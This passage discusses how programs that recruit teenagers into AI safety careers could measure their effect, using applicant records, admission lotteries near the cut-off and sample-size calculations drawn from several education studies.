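Alumni who return as counselors already know how the program teaches, and they cost little. In *Tiny Nation, Big Talent*, Korydova and Kruglik credit mentoring by former medalists, along with free training and a broad early search, for Mongolia's two consecutive top-20 finishes at the IMO. Because this is a case study of one success, it can't show which of these mattered. College-age counselors probably can't judge research plans in AI safety, so experienced researchers would have to do some of the teaching. A program should also invite back alumni who chose other fields, because if every counselor works on AI safety, pupils may feel expected to do the same.

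A program could stay in contact with its students because the effect of a few days or weeks may fade. The children who became inventors after moving to inventive cities had years of exposure, and a camp could extend the exposure it gives with a mentor, a yearly reunion and small grants for summer projects. *Marginal Effects of Merit Aid for Low-Income Students* (Angrist, Autor and Pallais, 2021) reports the most relevant experiment, and its result is discouraging. It studied a Nebraska college scholarship that came either alone or with special classes, peer mentoring and advice, and the extra support made no clear difference to enrollment or degrees. The question remains open, because that comparison covered only two years of students and the support was not meant to draw anyone into a particular field.

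A program doesn't need an experiment to justify telling families its aim, because parents cannot properly consent to a program whose purpose they don't know. Two sentences on the home page would be enough: "Some of our donors hope that students will go on to work on making AI safe. You do not need to share that hope to come." Disclosing the aim may reduce applications. Leaf's *Lessons from two years of talent search pilots* reports that a course called The Mathematics of Morality drew five times as many applications as one called Dilemmas and Dangers in AI. The courses differed in subject as well as title, so some pupils may have preferred mathematics.

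Late starters are worth recruiting because most adult stars in sport were not stars as juniors, and because people in their twenties and thirties can start work sooner than teenagers. A camp for teenagers can't do much for them directly, but funders can reserve part of the budget for older recruits, and later fellowships can avoid favoring camp alumni. Nobody knows whether careers in AI safety resemble careers in sport, so the first reason may not apply.

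### Keeping records of every applicant

Programs often judge their effect by asking participants. In *Two positions at Non-Trivial*, a former fellow of Non-Trivial, a program for young people, says they were interested in cybersecurity before the fellowship and now plan to work on AI safety. The fellow may be right that the fellowship caused the change, but someone interested in cybersecurity might well have found AI safety anyway.

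To do better, a program has to know what became of the people it turned away. For each applicant it would record:

- a permanent identification number
- the mark for each part of the application, and the decision
- what the applicant plans to study and do, asked before the decision
- permission from the applicant, and from a parent if needed, to look up their education and work later

MATS, the research fellowship, had about 2,200 applicants for its summer 2026 round, and 569 of them said they had applied before. According to MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*, the form asked only for a yes or no, so the analysis could not show which earlier round they had applied to, as it could have if each applicant had a permanent number.

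Rockefeller University in New York keeps better records than most. Its outreach program, RockEDU, places high-school students in research laboratories. The university's *Rockefeller Outreach shares insights on how to keep young students in science* describes enrollment data on 6,814 past applicants, which the university is using to track who stays in science. These official records include people who would not answer a survey.

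RockEDU also surveyed 63 alumni of its main summer program in February 2026. All of them had pursued science or engineering majors, over half had graduate degrees, and 55 percent were still in touch with their mentors. The university contrasts this with national figures, in which 40 to 60 percent of students who plan on such a major do not complete one. But the 63 chose to reply, and the program had selected them for their interest in science. A much fairer comparison would be between those of the 6,814 applicants who just got a place and those who just missed one.

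### Drawing lots near the cut-off

A lottery would be fairer still. Suppose a camp has 60 places and 400 applicants. Its readers admit the 20 strongest applicants, reject the 300 weakest, and draw lots among the remaining 80 for the last 40 places. Any later difference between the 40 winners and the 40 losers, beyond what chance would produce, is the effect of winning a place. The comparison excludes the 20 applicants admitted without a draw.

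The scholarship that Angrist and colleagues studied worked this way for five years. Its funder guaranteed awards to roughly the top 15 percent of applicants, rejected the bottom 10 percent, and held a lottery among the rest, who numbered more than 8,000 in total.

Owen and Varian (2018), in *Optimizing the tie-breaker regression discontinuity design*, calculated how much a lottery of this kind adds to a simple comparison of people on either side of a cut-off. In their basic model, half of the applicants get a place. If a share *d* of applicants enters the lottery, the study is as informative as a cut-off comparison with this many times more people:

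1 + 3*d*² × (2 − *d*²)

The result is 1 with no lottery, 1.06 with a tenth of applicants in the lottery, 2.3 with half, and 4 with all of them. But the formula does not fit a camp that admits only 15 percent, which gains more from a small lottery. When Owen and Varian drew lots only within the second tenth of applicants from the top, the study needed about 60 percent as many people as a cut-off comparison.

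An AI safety program could learn from how the summer science programs studied in *STEM Summer Programs for Underrepresented Youth Increase STEM Degrees* (Cohodes, Ho and Robles, 2022) admitted students by random draw. The university's research office ran the draw, so program staff didn't control it. The office drew separately for young men and women and took regional priorities into account, which let the programs keep the mix of students they wanted. In the first year, staff also admitted a few applicants without a draw, and the researchers left them out of the analysis.

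Before the first lottery, the organizers should publish a definition of success, such as full-time work or doctoral study in AI safety within eight years. They should also count the people who go on to work on making AI more powerful. Someone who does not know which applicants won the lottery should do both counts.

### How many people the test needs

Suppose 10 percent of the losers later enter AI safety, and the organizers want to be able to detect a rise to 20 percent among the winners. By convention, they accept a 5 percent risk of finding an effect when there is none (the significance level) and ask for an 80 percent chance of finding the effect if it is real (the power). Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues (2026), in *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*, give this formula for the number of people in each group:

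*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the rates among losers and winners, 1.96 comes from the significance level, and 0.84 from the power. The example gives 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.16) ÷ 0.01, or 196. *Statistical primer* (Hickey, Grant and colleagues, 2018) uses a slightly different formula that gives 199. So the camp needs about 200 people in each group, which takes five years at 40 lottery places a year.

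The answer depends heavily on the size of the effect, because halving the effect roughly quadruples the number of people needed.

| Enter the field without the camp | With the camp | People needed in each group | Years at 40 places a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30% | 60 | 1.5 |
| 10% | 20% | 200 | 5 |
| 2% | 7% | 270 | 7 |
| 10% | 15% | 685 | 17 |

In practice, each group would need to be somewhat larger. Between 77 and 87 percent of the winners in the science lottery took up their places. If 85 percent of a camp's winners attend, a 10-point effect on those who attend becomes an 8.5-point difference between winners and losers, and each group needs about 260 people. If the organizers also lose track of a tenth of the people in each group, they need about 290 per group, which would take just over seven years.

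Even a successful test would leave a lot of uncertainty about how many places it takes to gain one extra recruit. If 20 of 200 losers and 40 of 200 winners entered the field, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 17 percentage points, or between one extra recruit for every 33 places and one for every 6.

### Objections to the lottery

Many camps are too small to do this alone. SPARC takes about 30 students, so if it admitted 10 outright and drew lots for the other 20 places, it would need ten years to fill 200 places by lottery. Hickey and colleagues suggest pooling participants across centers when one cannot recruit enough. Five camps with 40 lottery places each could reach 200 in one summer. Each camp would have to compare its own winners with its own losers, and all five would have to define success the same way. The pooled result would be an average, so it could hide the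 fact that one camp worked very well and the other four had no effect.

Career outcomes take even longer to measure. A 17-year-old who enters the fifth lottery, in 2031, will finish college in about 2036, by which time the results may be too late to guide anyone if AI progresses quickly. Sooner than that, the program can measure what pupils study, whether they take a course on AI safety, and whether they apply for a research fellowship. These outcomes are more common than careers in the field, so testing for an effect on them may require fewer people. Detecting a rise from 30 to 50 percent in the share who take a course would require about 90 people in each group.

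Small organizations have already used lotteries to test their programs. Animal Advocacy Careers, a nonprofit that helps people find work that benefits animals, ran one lottery for careers advice with 134 applicants and another for an online course with 321. After six months, the winners of both reported somewhat more progress than the losers on some measures. But more losers than winners had dropped out of the surveys, and when another research group reanalyzed the data, none of the differences was statistically significant. The nonprofit also looked up people's jobs on LinkedIn, which didn't require anyone to reply.

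Early results can also change what a program does, even if they come too soon to show a change of career. Three months after a residential program in 2023, Leaf compared the pupils it had accepted with those it had narrowly rejected. The benefits were smaller than it had hoped, given the cost, so it shelved residential programs and moved to cheaper online courses.

The camp has only 60 places with or without a lottery, and application readers usually can't say with confidence which of two similar applicants is better. By using a lottery, the camp at least admits this, though some people will find it cruel to let chance decide whether a teenager gets a place. The camp should explain the lottery on the application form and tell applicants who lose that they had qualified for the draw. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* recommends letters that direct people to other ways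 of building their skills. Such letters would be kind, but if the rejected applicants take up the suggestions, the study will measure what the camp adds beyond those alternatives.

A program that still doesn't want to reject applicants by lottery can randomize invitations instead. *Degrees of Mobility* (Dynarski, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers used state records to find able pupils from poor families and encouraged some of them to apply to Michigan's flagship university. A camp could send its problem set to 200 randomly chosen schools and compare their strongest pupils with those at 200 other schools. Nobody would lose a place, but few of the invited pupils would end up at the camp, so the study would need far more people than a lottery would.

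The hardest objection is that most of a camp's value may come from one or two exceptional people, whom the readers would admit without a lottery, so the comparison would miss them. Putting everyone in the lottery would include them, but the test would still be too small. If 1 percent of pupils become exceptional researchers without the camp and 2 percent do so with it, detecting the difference would take about 2,300 people in each group, or 58 years of lotteries.

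It is also unclear whether the camp does more for these people than for the rest. Recording their plans before the camp would give some idea of how much those plans changed. A program will have to rely on judgment when deciding whether to admit them. But the lottery measures the effect of the other 40 places, which helps funders decide whether to pay for 60 places or only 20.
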